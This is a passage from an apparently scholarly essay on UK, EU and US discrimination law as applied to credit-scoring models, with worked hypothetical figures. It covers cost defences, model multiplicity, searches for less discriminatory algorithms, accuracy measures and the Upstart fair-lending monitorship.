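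Courts sometimes recognise a cost argument presented under another name. Dermot O'Brien, a barrister who sat as a part-time judge from 1978 to 2005, asked for a pension in proportion to the one that full-time judges receive. The government defended its refusal partly as a fair distribution of the money available for judges' pensions, which was in substance an argument about cost. In *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice* (Hope and Hale, 2013), the Supreme Court rejected the defence and held that he was entitled to the pension.

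In *Woodcock* (2010), Underhill suggested dropping the rule that cost alone cannot justify discrimination and asking only whether the cost of avoiding it would be disproportionately high. His example was a practice whose discriminatory impact was trivial but would be enormously expensive to correct. Under the rule, an employer in that position loses if it admits that money is its only reason, but may win if it comes up with another. That criticism is fair, and his alternative would still stop employers from escaping liability by pointing to any extra expense.

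The best argument for the rule is that without it, an employer could meet two of the three *Bilka* requirements just by choosing the cheapest practice. If the employer's aim is to spend as little as possible, that practice is always appropriate, and it is always necessary because no alternative costs as little. The tribunal would be left with only the final comparison of harm and need. If the employer has to name some other need, the tribunal can measure the alternatives against it.

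Suppose an employer has 100 staff, of whom 40 are at the top of the pay scale and 60 are still climbing. Each point on the scale is worth £500 a year. Slowing progression from three points a year to one saves £60,000 in the first year, all of it from the 60, who lose £1,000 each. If the aim is to cut next year's pay bill by £60,000, a tribunal can ask why the employer didn't take £600 from everyone. The employer may have a good reason, since people at the top would need an actual pay cut and their contracts may forbid it, but it has to give that reason and the tribunal can test it. Curtis expects disputes after *Heskett* to shift to alternatives like this one.

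So the rule excludes few defences by itself. Its value depends on how closely a tribunal examines the means, and the examination in *Woodcock* was weak.

### The two models under this test

Suppose the lender operates in Britain, where the Equality Act also covers loans. It uses Model A, and a rejected Black applicant points to Model B.

If the lender's only reason for using Model A is that Model B costs $50,000 more to run, its defence fails at once. The lender will therefore say that it aims to lend to people who will repay. That is a real need, and Model A is an appropriate way to meet it. The lender then has to prove that Model A is necessary, even though the default rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.1% under Model B. If the court accepts that this small difference matters, it still has to weigh the harm to Black applicants against the lender's need. It can then count the full $350,000,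 including the $50,000 that could not have justified Model A alone. The applicant has the better case, with 1,600 approvals a year weighed against 3.5% of profit, but the court has no formula for deciding.

*Heskett* would help a weaker lender. A lender that made only $200,000 a year would lose $150,000 of that under Model B and could argue that it has to live within its means, but a lender making $10 million could not. The defence would then depend on the lender's finances, which is close to what the Court objected to in *Roks*, where the defendant was a state.

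The lender would have more trouble justifying its $100 surcharge on borrowers who don't shop around. A court that doesn't accept avoiding extra cost as an aim has little reason to accept protecting revenue. In *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives the example of Princeton Review, an American tutoring company whose prices varied by neighbourhood and were higher where many people of Asian descent lived. He argues that such pricing can be indirect discrimination in EU law, but that the proportionality test is often difficult to apply and victims may never learn that others paid less. His analysis excludes prices based on risk, so it is relevant to the surcharge but not to Model A.

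In a well-known 2018 ruling, Finland's discrimination tribunal found against Svea Ekonomi, a lender whose credit-scoring system used applicants' sex, first language, age and place of residence. Because the system used protected traits openly, the ruling offers little guidance on how a court would treat a neutral model that is merely cheaper.

American courts could adopt the rule that cost alone cannot justify a practice without changing much. The footnote on dollar cost in *Robinson* already resembles "cost plus", and Title VII's requirement that a practice be job related has a similar effect. But the rule would not resolve the dispute over Model B, because an American lender would justify Model A by its predictions and raise cost only when the applicants proposed the alternative. At that stage, British and European courts consider cost when they ask whether the practice is proportionate.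 This test is closest to the American reasonable-cost rule.

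## Whether an equally good, less discriminatory model usually exists

Model B costs $350,000 a year more than Model A, and under most of the rules on cost the lender can argue that this is too much. The lender's defence would be much weaker if a rejected applicant proposed a model that cost no more to run, led to no more defaults and approved more Black applicants. Even a court that rejected every costlier alternative could accept that model. Some scholars think that firms can almost always find one like it. Mathematical results mostly support this view, but the results of experiments on credit data are more mixed.

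### Many models with the same error rate

A developer trains a predictive model by searching a large family of possible models for one that fits past records well. The loss of a model *f*, written L(*f*), measures how badly it predicts, for example by the share of applicants it classifies wrongly. If *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss, the models that are about as good as the best are those for which

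L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small margin. How large the margin may be is partly a legal question. Model multiplicity is the existence of many models within it that decide individual cases differently.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, illustrate the idea with ten people. If the best achievable model gets one person wrong, that person could be any of the ten, so ten different models can have the same 10% error rate. With 100 people and ten mistakes, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of mistakes. Developers couldn't train a model to produce most of these sets, because a model has to treat people with identical inputs alike. But some of the rest will spread the mistakes more evenly between groups.

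Suppose the hypothetical lender finds a Model C that costs the same to run as Model A and gives different decisions for only 1,600 applicants. With Model C, the lender refuses 800 white applicants it would approve with Model A, and approves 800 Black applicants it would refuse. If 5% of each 800 would default, the switch removes 40 defaults and adds 40. The lender still makes 50,000 loans and has 2,000 defaults. It now approves 53% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, so the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.72 at no extra cost to the lender, though it remains below four-fifths.

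### The claim that one almost always exists

Black and colleagues claim that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another that performs equally well with less disparate impact. They argue that models used for credit and hiring are far from perfect, so they make many errors that could be distributed differently. Experiments also suggest that many prediction problems have a large set of about equally accurate models. A developer who looks only at accuracy picks from that set without regard to disparity, and is very unlikely to choose the least discriminatory model by chance.

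The argument is sound, but it does not establish how much less discriminatory the alternative would be. A lender whose model has a disparity only a hundredth of a percentage point above the lowest in the set has still failed to find the least discriminatory model. Black and colleagues count an alternative only if it achieves a "meaningful reduction" in disparity, and they accept that a search may not find a large reduction.

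They also acknowledge that a developer with unlimited data would find a single most accurate model. Real developers have limited data, so several models can tie for the best achievable performance. Even a lender with perfect estimates of risk could reduce its disparity at a small cost. Approving someone just past the hypothetical lender's break-even point, with a 7.5% chance of default, would cost it only about $10 on average. Swapping which applicants near the cutoff are approved therefore costs the lender almost nothing, but swaps further from the cutoff are expensive.

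Black and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence. In one, Amanda Coston and two co-authors trained many versions of a tool for assessing criminal risk and found alternatives whose accuracy was within 1% of the baseline's and whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10% lower. This is weak support for a claim about lending, both because the tool assesses criminal risk and because Coston's method picks a model at random from a collection for each decision. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that if a lender did this, a refused applicant could reapply until a more favourable model came up.

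The other example comes from a real lender, the financial technology company Upstart, which uses machine learning and information about borrowers' education to decide on consumer loans. In December 2020 it agreed with two civil-rights groups to let an independent monitor test its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, then looked for alternative models by trying different subsets of the inputs and different training settings.

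Scores on Upstart's own performance measure, which covered default and early repayment, varied with the data used to train and test the model. The monitor used that variation to decide which models to treat as equivalent. One alternative reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants and scored within 10 points of the baseline's average, a range the monitor associated with 68% confidence. Another reduced them further but fell outside that range, though it was still within the 20 points the monitor associated with 95% confidence. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

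This is the best evidence that a working credit model had a less discriminatory alternative, though Upstart never accepted that the alternatives were equally good. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* has five co-authors, two of whom had advised one of the civil-rights groups during the project. The search took nearly two years, and by the time the monitor published the alternatives, Upstart had replaced the model they were meant to improve on.

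### How a search works

A developer can look for a less discriminatory model while building the original one, in four steps:

1. Fix a baseline. The developer chooses a model to improve on, a measure of performance and a measure of disparity. It also needs to know or estimate the race and sex of the people in its records.
2. Generate candidates by changing something in how it builds the model.
3. Compare the candidates on held-out data, meaning records that it kept out of training.
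4. Keep the candidates that no other candidate beats on both performance and disparity.

Most of the skill in searching for a less discriminatory model lies in generating candidates. The simplest change is to drop or replace an input. Trying every combination is impractical, since 20 inputs give more than a million subsets, but software can concentrate on the promising ones. The developer can also collect more records on an underrepresented group, or give more weight to that group's existing records. It can vary the training settings, or just retrain from a different random starting point.

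Changing what the model predicts can matter more than any of these. A lender could define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks of missed payments and see how the disparity changes. Black and colleagues describe research on selecting tax audits. When researchers predicted how much tax people had failed to report, instead of whether they had failed to report any, the recommended audits shifted away from poorer and Black taxpayers.

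A developer can also add a fairness term to the loss and train the model to minimise L(*f*) + λD(*f*), where D is the disparity and λ is the weight given to it. This is efficient but legally riskier, because the training process uses applicants' race or sex. Scholars disagree about when that becomes disparate treatment. Black and colleagues consider it safer to train models without those traits and use the traits only to compare the resulting models. They argue that *Ricci* does not forbid this, because nobody has a settled expectation about a model the firm has not yet adopted. Their argument looks less secure since the Office of Legal Counsel objected, in a 2026 opinion, to legal pressure on employers to adjust decisions by race.

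The table shows what the hypothetical lender might find on held-out data. Every candidate makes 50,000 loans.

| Model | How the lender made it | Defaults | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 2,000 | 0.63 |
| B | Added a fairness term | 2,050 | 0.81 |
| C | Trained again from a different random start | 2,000 | 0.72 |
| D | Dropped an input | 2,030 | 0.70 |
| E | Added an input | 1,980 | 0.60 |

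The lender can discard A, which has as many defaults as C and a lower ratio, and D, which is worse than C on both counts. It cannot rank B, C and E without deciding how many more defaults it would accept for a higher ratio. E is the most accurate, so it serves as *f*\*. C is within the margin if ε is at least 20 defaults, and B is within it only if ε is at least 70 defaults.

Developers who already compare models can add a measure of disparity at very little cost. But models that predict equally well can still differ in operating cost. Black and colleagues note, for example, that a model with more inputs may need more data for every decision.

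### Searching every linear model

Trying out candidate models can show that a better one exists but not that none does. Gillis and colleagues designed a search that can show either for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve the applicant if the total is high enough. The search looks for the weights that give the smallest disparity without refusing a larger share of the people who would repay, or approving a larger share of those who would default, than the baseline model does.

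They use two conditions because models with the same accuracy can earn different profits. If a model approves one more good borrower and one more defaulter, its accuracy stays the same, but the hypothetical lender is about $5,100 worse off.

The software divides the possible weights into regions, calculates the smallest disparity any model in each region could achieve, and discards the regions that cannot beat the best model so far. When no regions remain, the best model found is proven optimal. If no set of weights meets the conditions, this proves that no alternative exists among linear models with those inputs. A more complex model or better data might still provide one.

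Gillis and colleagues tried this on three public datasets: 10,459 applications for home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German loan records, and 32,561 census records used to predict income. They trained two baseline models on each dataset and imagined three situations, including a tightening of credit and a change in repayment rates, which made 18 audits with an hour of computing time for each. They measured disparity as the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The groups were men and women, except in the FICO data, where they compared people with short and long credit records.

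The researchers found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits and certified it as optimal in 14. On the German data, a linear model matched one of the two baselines, a more complex model called a random forest, only after they relaxed the conditions slightly, a result they regard as a refutation.

These results come from the same records the software searched. When Gillis and colleagues applied the new models to fresh records, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits. But in all 12 audits on the FICO and German data, the new models approved a larger share of defaulters than the baseline did. The table shows two of the audits.

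| | Gap in refusals of good borrowers: baseline | Alternative | Share of defaulters approved: baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, searched records | 13.9% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| FICO, fresh records | 10.2% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| German, searched records | 12.3% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 28.8% |
| German, fresh records | 6.9% | 4.7% | 34.4% | 62.3% |

The FICO alternative looks promising because it removes most of the gap and approves only slightly more defaulters. The German one would serve a lender very badly. With 56 inputs and only 200 German records, the software could find weights that suited those 200 people and few others. Its certificate of optimality was correct for those records but of little use for predicting outcomes for new applicants.

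### Why a gain on past data may vanish

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, as long as no two applicants are identical, someone can write a rule that makes no mistakes on one set of records and has no disparity on another. The rule approves only those who repaid in the first set and everyone in the second. It would beat almost any real model on those records, but it is useless for new applicants. This is an extreme case of overfitting, and milder cases are hard to tell apart from genuine learning.

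Even an honest search tends to understate the chosen model's disparity, because it favours models whose measured gap is small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 percentage points between white and Black approval rates. If the lender tests each on a different sample of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, chance will typically move the measured gap by about two points in either direction. The lowest of the 100 measured gaps will be about 14.5 points, but a lender that adopts that model will find a gap of about 20 points among new applicants.

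A developer can guard against this by testing the winning model again on unused records. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court cannot count on having such records, because the plaintiff may have seen all the data by the time of trial. They conclude that no formula based only on past data can define a less discriminatory model, so their definition requires the alternative to be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A judge comparing two models of the same kind can usually rely on their measured results. If the plaintiff replaces a simple model with a very complex one, the judge also has to ask whether the new model has just memorised the past data.

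A firm may learn only after deployment that another model was less discriminatory. Suppose two models look identical during development and the firm picks one at random. Data from a year of real applicants then show that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues would judge whether the firm did wrong on the data it had when it chose, but they regard all the data as relevant to which model it should use from now on. This is fair to the firm, but a rejected applicant might then win a change of model without winning compensation for the earlier rejection.

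Lenders also lack repayment records for the people an alternative model would help. Model A refused the 800 Black applicants whom Model C would approve, so the lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid. The 5% default rate that makes Model C look as good as Model A is an estimate based on other borrowers. The lender could improve the estimate by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or by finding out how they repaid other lenders. Without such evidence, each side can dispute whether the two models perform equally well.

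### Two mathematical objections

A defendant might argue that a trade-off between accuracy and equal approval rates is inevitable, because a perfectly accurate model would approve different shares of two groups whose repayment rates differ. Laufer and colleagues accept that a perfect model would do this, and calculate when that difference forces a trade-off. In a simple version of their measure, a model's score is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, so a perfect model scores 1.

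Suppose 90% of the lender's 80,000 white applicants and 80% of its 20,000 Black applicants would repay. A perfect model would have a gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates. The least damaging way to close the gap would be to refuse 8,000 white applicants who would have repaid, out of 88,000 good borrowers in all, which would lower the score to about 0.91. For any model that scores 0.91 or less, some way of approving applicants scores at least as well and has no gap. A model that approved 90% of good borrowers and 10% of defaulters would score only 0.80, so the limit is unlikely to affect a real lender.

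However, the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay, which no lender has in advance. It shows that arithmetic alone does not make the disparity necessary, but it does not provide a model that anyone could build. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The other objection is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a model with less disparity and equal performance exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A lender that sorts its applicants into 50 types and either approves or refuses each type has about 1.1 quadrillion possible policies. Each type it approves changes both profit and disparity by its own amount, so the search is like choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total.

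The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model gives a defendant less protection than it seems to. If the lender knows each type's chance of repaying, a fast method can get very close to the smallest possible disparity, and only the exact minimum is hard to find. A defendant can therefore reasonably cite this difficulty for missing a tiny improvement, but would find it harder to justify missing a large one. The audits by Gillis and colleagues also suggest that the exact problem is often manageable in practice, since the software solved many of them within minutes.

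### When to stop retraining

A search that never guarantees the best answer could go on forever. Richard Pace, who is sceptical of such searches, has complained that nobody has proposed any limits on the time and money a lender must spend on them. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose such a limit in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, first posted in December 2025. It applies to the simplest kind of search, in which a firm repeatedly trains the same type of model with random variations and keeps the one with the least disparity.

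Their rule is to stop when the expected benefit of one more model is smaller than its cost. The firm does not know the expected benefit, but it can calculate an upper limit by multiplying two numbers. One is the largest improvement the next model could bring, which can't exceed the present gap. The other is a limit on the probability that the next model will be an improvement at all. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, that limit is

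1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where δ is the chance of error the firm accepts, for example 5%. The limit is about 7.4% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, another model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.74 points after 100 models, and 0.1 points after 1,000. A lender that thinks an expected gain of less than 0.1 points isn't worth the cost can stop at about 1,000, and has a calculation to show a court. The guarantee holds even if the firm checks the results after every model and decides as it goes.

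Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. The actual gain from training more models fell quickly. After about 60 models, another one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The rule typically continued for tens of models too many, or longer on the mortgage data. These extra models cost almost nothing to train. The researchers trained about four million models for an estimated $165, although a lender would also have to pay staff to run the search and validate the result.

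The variation among their models supports multiplicity. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. But they trained each model on no more than 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, and Hays and colleagues expect more data to make the models more alike and leave less to gain.

Laufer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with smaller gains. They trained 100 models at a time, picked the one with the least disparity and tested it on fresh records. On census data about income, its gap in selection rates was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the 100 models. Performance improved slightly for random forests but got worse for logistic regression, a standard linear method. On the German loan records, where the gap was small to begin with, they found no statistically significant reduction.

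The selected model was often not the best of the 100 on fresh records. It was the best only about 30% of the time when the models were random forests trained on the census data from different random starting points. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as proof of wrongdoing.

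A calculation that more retraining is pointless applies only to the kind of retraining the firm chose. A new input or a different definition of default could still bring a large improvement. In an example that Black and colleagues take from *American Banker*, the software vendor FairPlay found no suitable alternative for lenders in 100 searches but found some in 300. A firm that wanted to avoid finding an alternative could pick a narrow search, run it thoroughly and present the calculation as evidence that none exists.

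### Comparing different types of model

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a horizontal search, which compares several types of model, such as logistic regression and random forests. A vertical search adjusts one type of model. A lender with few resources could do the horizontal search first, or instead of the vertical one. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing the CFPB over its new credit rule.

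Samad and colleagues take their method from a 2021 paper by Lee and Floridi, who regard fairness as a comparison between the available options, not a mathematical standard that a model either meets or fails. The lender quantifies its real objectives, such as how many people get loans and how much minority applicants are harmed. It then builds several types of model, checks which inputs act as stand-ins for race, and plots the results to see the trade-offs between them. Lee and Floridi applied this method to mortgage applications from 2011. Samad and colleagues apply it to applications from 2021, comparing models that use race as an input with models that do not.

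The method takes little computation and shows the trade-offs, but it leaves the lender to choose among them, and it cannot show that no alternative exists. Samad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the alliance used a more intensive technique while training mortgage models. That technique reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, reportedly without a loss of accuracy. The alliance's partner in that project was FairPlay, which sells such searches to lenders.

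Public mortgage data have a serious weakness for this purpose because, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report whether they approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model that predicts approvals accurately reproduces lenders' past decisions, including any that were discriminatory. An alternative that matches its accuracy may not match its default rate. The mortgage results of Hays and colleagues have the same problem, and their other datasets record income and employment rather than credit risk. The FICO and German data do concern credit risk, but they provide much weaker evidence that there is an alternative that costs the lender nothing.

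### Which disparity to reduce

Whether a model counts as less discriminatory also depends on what the developer measures. Equal approval rates, the usual goal, can hide unequal error rates. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans, and 90 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants would repay. A model approves 60 from each group, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. But if 58 of the white borrowers and 44 of the Black borrowers repay, the model has approved 64% of the white applicants who would repay and only 55% of the Black applicants who would. Sixteen Black borrowers also default, compared with two white borrowers, and a default can damage a person's credit for years.

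Spencer Caro and Scott Nelson have therefore proposed a measure that combines the gap in approval rates with the gap in errors, according to Gillis and colleagues. It would detect the problem in this example, though someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each gap. A developer that must protect several groups will find fewer acceptable models. Upstart's monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a new disparity for another protected group, even if it helped Black applicants.

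Whether an alternative model helps a plaintiff can also depend on how disparity is measured. Gillis and colleagues reduced the gap between groups in how often good borrowers were refused, which does not necessarily bring approval rates closer together. A disparate-impact claim usually begins with selection rates, so a lender could object that a model with more equal error rates but the same adverse impact ratio does not reduce the disparity alleged in the lawsuit.

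## How large a loss of accuracy or money is too large

A lender usually keeps the version of a model that scores best on its chosen performance measure. An alternative with less disparate impact therefore tends to score a little worse, even if the difference would barely affect the lender's accounts. If the alternative, Model B, produces 50 more defaults a year than the lender's Model A, somebody has to decide whether the two are still comparable. The law gives no figure for this, so lenders have mostly set their own.

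### From a ranking to a dollar figure

Developers commonly judge a credit model by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The AUC describes the whole ranking, but a lender uses the ranking only at its approval cutoff. Suppose ten people apply for loans. Eight would repay (R) and two would default (D), and the lender approves the five its model ranks safest.

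| Model | Ranking, safest first | AUC | Defaults among the five approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | RRRRR RRDRD | 0.94 | 0 |
| Y | RRRRR DDRRR | 0.63 | 0 |
| Z | RRRRD RRRRD | 0.75 | 1 |

Replacing X with Y reduces the AUC by almost a third but costs the lender nothing, because all the extra mistakes involve applicants it refuses anyway. Z has a higher AUC than Y, but it is the only one of the three that leads the lender to approve someone who defaults. The contrast would rarely be this sharp with thousands of applicants, but mistakes far from the cutoff still wouldn't change any decisions.

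Another common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, has a similar weakness. It is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of good borrowers and the share of defaulters that a model would approve. The lender may not use the cutoff that produces this gap.

To find out what a loss of accuracy costs, the lender has to count the decisions that change at its own cutoff and value them. Gillis and colleagues show that a lender that earns *R* on a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default makes the most money by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is at least *L*/(*L* + *R*). In their experiments, they assume as a rule of thumb that three good accounts make up for one default, which puts the cutoff at 75%. The hypothetical lender, which earns about $440 on a good loan and breaks even at a 7% chance of default, needs about 13 good accounts to make up for one default.

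The loss from Model B's 50 extra defaults depends on these figures. The hypothetical lender loses $300,000. A lender that also earned $440 on each good loan but needed only three good loans to cover a default would lose about $88,000. A court that set the same permitted fall in accuracy for every lender would therefore allow very different financial losses.

### Whether the extra defaults are real

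Suppose the lender tested Model A on one set of applicants and Model B on another, made 50,000 loans with each, and counted 2,000 defaults under A and 2,050 under B. Chance typically moves each count by about 44 and the difference between them by about 62 (the standard error of the difference), so the 50 extra defaults are only 0.8 standard errors. Even if the models were equally accurate, B would do at least this much worse about one time in five. The 95% range for the true difference runs from 72 fewer defaults under B to 172 more, or from a saving of about $430,000 to a loss of just over $1 million.

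On that evidence, the lender has not shown that B is less accurate. It can get a much clearer answer by testing both models on the same people. Of the 50,000 loans each model approves, 48,400 are the same, and those borrowers will repay or default whichever model approved them. The difference in defaults therefore depends only on the 1,600 people approved by A alone and the 1,600 approved by B alone. If 80 of the first group and 130 of the second default, the standard error falls to about 14. The difference of 50 is about 3.6 standard errors, and the range narrows to between 23 and 77 extra defaults, or about $140,000 to $460,000. B is almost certainly less accurate, but the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom.

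A loss can be statistically certain but unimportant. With enough records, a lender could prove that an alternative causes five extra defaults a year, which would cost it $30,000, or 0.3% of its profit.

The narrower range also depends on the figure of 130 defaults, which is only a prediction because a lender using Model A refused those 1,600 people. Each percentage point of error in the predicted default rate adds or removes 16 defaults, worth $96,000 a year. B is as accurate as A if 5% of these applicants would default, but the number of extra defaults nearly doubles if 11% would.

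A trial that approved 200 of these applicants at random would cost the lender about $9,500 on average, little compared with the sums in dispute. But if 8% of the 200 defaulted, the true default rate could still be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, so the lender would need a larger trial to settle the argument.

### One year or five

The answer also depends on how many years the lender spreads its one-off switching costs over. Suppose it would pay $500,000 to validate and install a new model and end its contract with the old vendor. The table adds that sum to the yearly costs of Model B and Model C. Model C causes no extra defaults and costs no more to run.

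| | Counted over one year | Yearly average over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Model B, total cost | $850,000 (8.5% of profit) | $450,000 (4.5%) |
| Model B, per additional Black applicant approved | $531 | $281 |
| Model C, total cost | $500,000 (5%) | $100,000 (1%) |
| Model C, per additional Black applicant approved | $625 | $125 |

The choice of period matters much more for Model C than for Model B, because most of B's cost recurs every year.

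A lender should average the cost of a new model over the time it would actually keep that model. A five-year average is misleading if the lender retrains its models every year. A lender that is about to replace its model anyway must pay for validation and installation whichever model it chooses, so it should count only the difference in cost between the options.

### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of such a decision concerns Upstart, the online lending company whose model an independent monitor tested. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using education data charged people more if they had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores, and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also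 adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that on average these colleges ranked equal to the rest.

That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. BLDS, the statistical consultancy that is now suing the CFPB, did some of the analysis.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives the main results. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor measured accuracy in points on Upstart's own error scale, where lower scores are better. Upstart keeps the scale's formula secret, and the public report omits the exact approval ratios. The monitor concentrated on two of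 the alternatives it found.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | Higher still, and at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Predicting default alone | Equally good | Misses more defaulters but wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

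Upstart would have gained directly from either model, because it earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the losses, and Upstart would have suffered if they had then stopped funding its loans. A court that treated profit as a business need would have to decide whose profit to count.

The 3.6% loss under Model 2 is close to the 3.5% that Model B would cost the hypothetical lender. But the monitor calculated the 3.6% figure by treating the original model's predictions as the truth, which makes almost any other model look worse. The original model also seems to have overestimated defaults, and nobody knew how the applicants it refused would have repaid. The real loss could therefore have been smaller than that.

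### Two ways to judge the same loss

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to judge whether an alternative model was accurate enough. The monitor allowed a loss of up to 10 points, which was the standard error of the original model's average across five slices of the data. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted any performance within that range by deploying the original model, so an alternative within the range would serve its business equally well. Model 2 met this test, but Model 4 did not. The monitor compared its approach to banding, in which an employer treats candidates with nearly equal test scores as tied. Courts have accepted banding where the differences between scores mean little.

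Upstart compared the old and new models on the same slices of data, at least 15 times, and checked whether the difference was statistically significant. It also argued that it could tolerate less error than an ordinary bank because it depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model's errors on five slices are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's error is five points higher on each. The standard error of the original's average is about 7 points, so the alternative is within the monitor's range. But it would fail Upstart's test because it does worse on every slice.

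Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether an alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether the loss matters. With enough data, a company using it would reject an alternative over a trivial difference. The monitor was right to object to that, but its own range doesn't measure importance either. The monitor calculated that 15 slices would have reduced the range from 10 points to about 5, though it thought 5 was probably too narrow because the slices overlapped. Under its approach, a company with more data could reject alternatives over smaller losses, even if those losses mattered no more to its business.

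Upstart typically updated its model only for an improvement of at least one point, because a smaller gain would not justify the cost of the update. That suggests a loss of less than one point would hardly matter to it. Model 2 was 4.8 points worse, so a one-point threshold would not have settled the dispute in the monitor's favour.

To test whether such differences last, the monitor also trained an original and an alternative model on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two slices out of five. This suggests that a measured advantage can disappear when conditions change. But the monitor acknowledged two limitations, which make the result suggestive at best. It had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so information from the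 test period had influenced the alternative, and the experiment used a simpler model than Upstart's.

Upstart had replaced its model by the time the monitor published these results, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to later versions. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (March 2024), which ended the project, reports that the two sides never agreed on this. Upstart had adopted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search and a rule against alternatives that create new disparities for other groups. It had also developed its own search technique but, citing operating costs, planned to use it to reduce disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80. In a statement on the outcome, Upstart said that its approach could substantially reduce disparities in approvals, a claim the monitor did not check.

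Upstart had also proposed offering some applicants lower rates through a special purpose credit programme, a kind of lending that the credit statute allows for disadvantaged groups. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on it or endorse it. Such programmes have since become harder to run because the CFPB's 2026 rule imposes new prohibitions and conditions on them, as Cooley notes.

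No court decided which standard was right. The monitor accepted that a judge might agree with Upstart, but warned that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative if it must perform exactly as well as the original model, so the lender's testing could become "window-dressing". That warning is persuasive, because the lender chose the original model for its score on the same measure.

### What other lenders tolerate

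Most lenders make these decisions in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside advisers about how fair-lending programmes work. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Most of those who discussed alternative models said their firm removed one input at a time and retrained the model, though a few firms built thousands of candidate models.

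Their tolerance for lost accuracy varied just as widely. Some accepted an alternative that performed within 1% or 2% of the original, and others accepted no loss at all. One adviser described modellers who started with a KS of 0.50 and rejected alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. Relman Colfax knew of lenders that would accept a fall of up to 5%, to 0.475, so the alternatives at 0.49 and 0.48 would pass. Another adviser had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Firms also used different measures, including AUC, KS, simple accuracy and a forecast of dollars lost, so a 1% tolerance at one firm may not be comparable with 1% at another.

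Firms nearly always decided case by case how large a loss of accuracy or money was too large. Staff responsible for the model's performance argued with staff responsible for fair lending, and the business side made the final decision. An executive could decide that an alternative model was not worth the loss and accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

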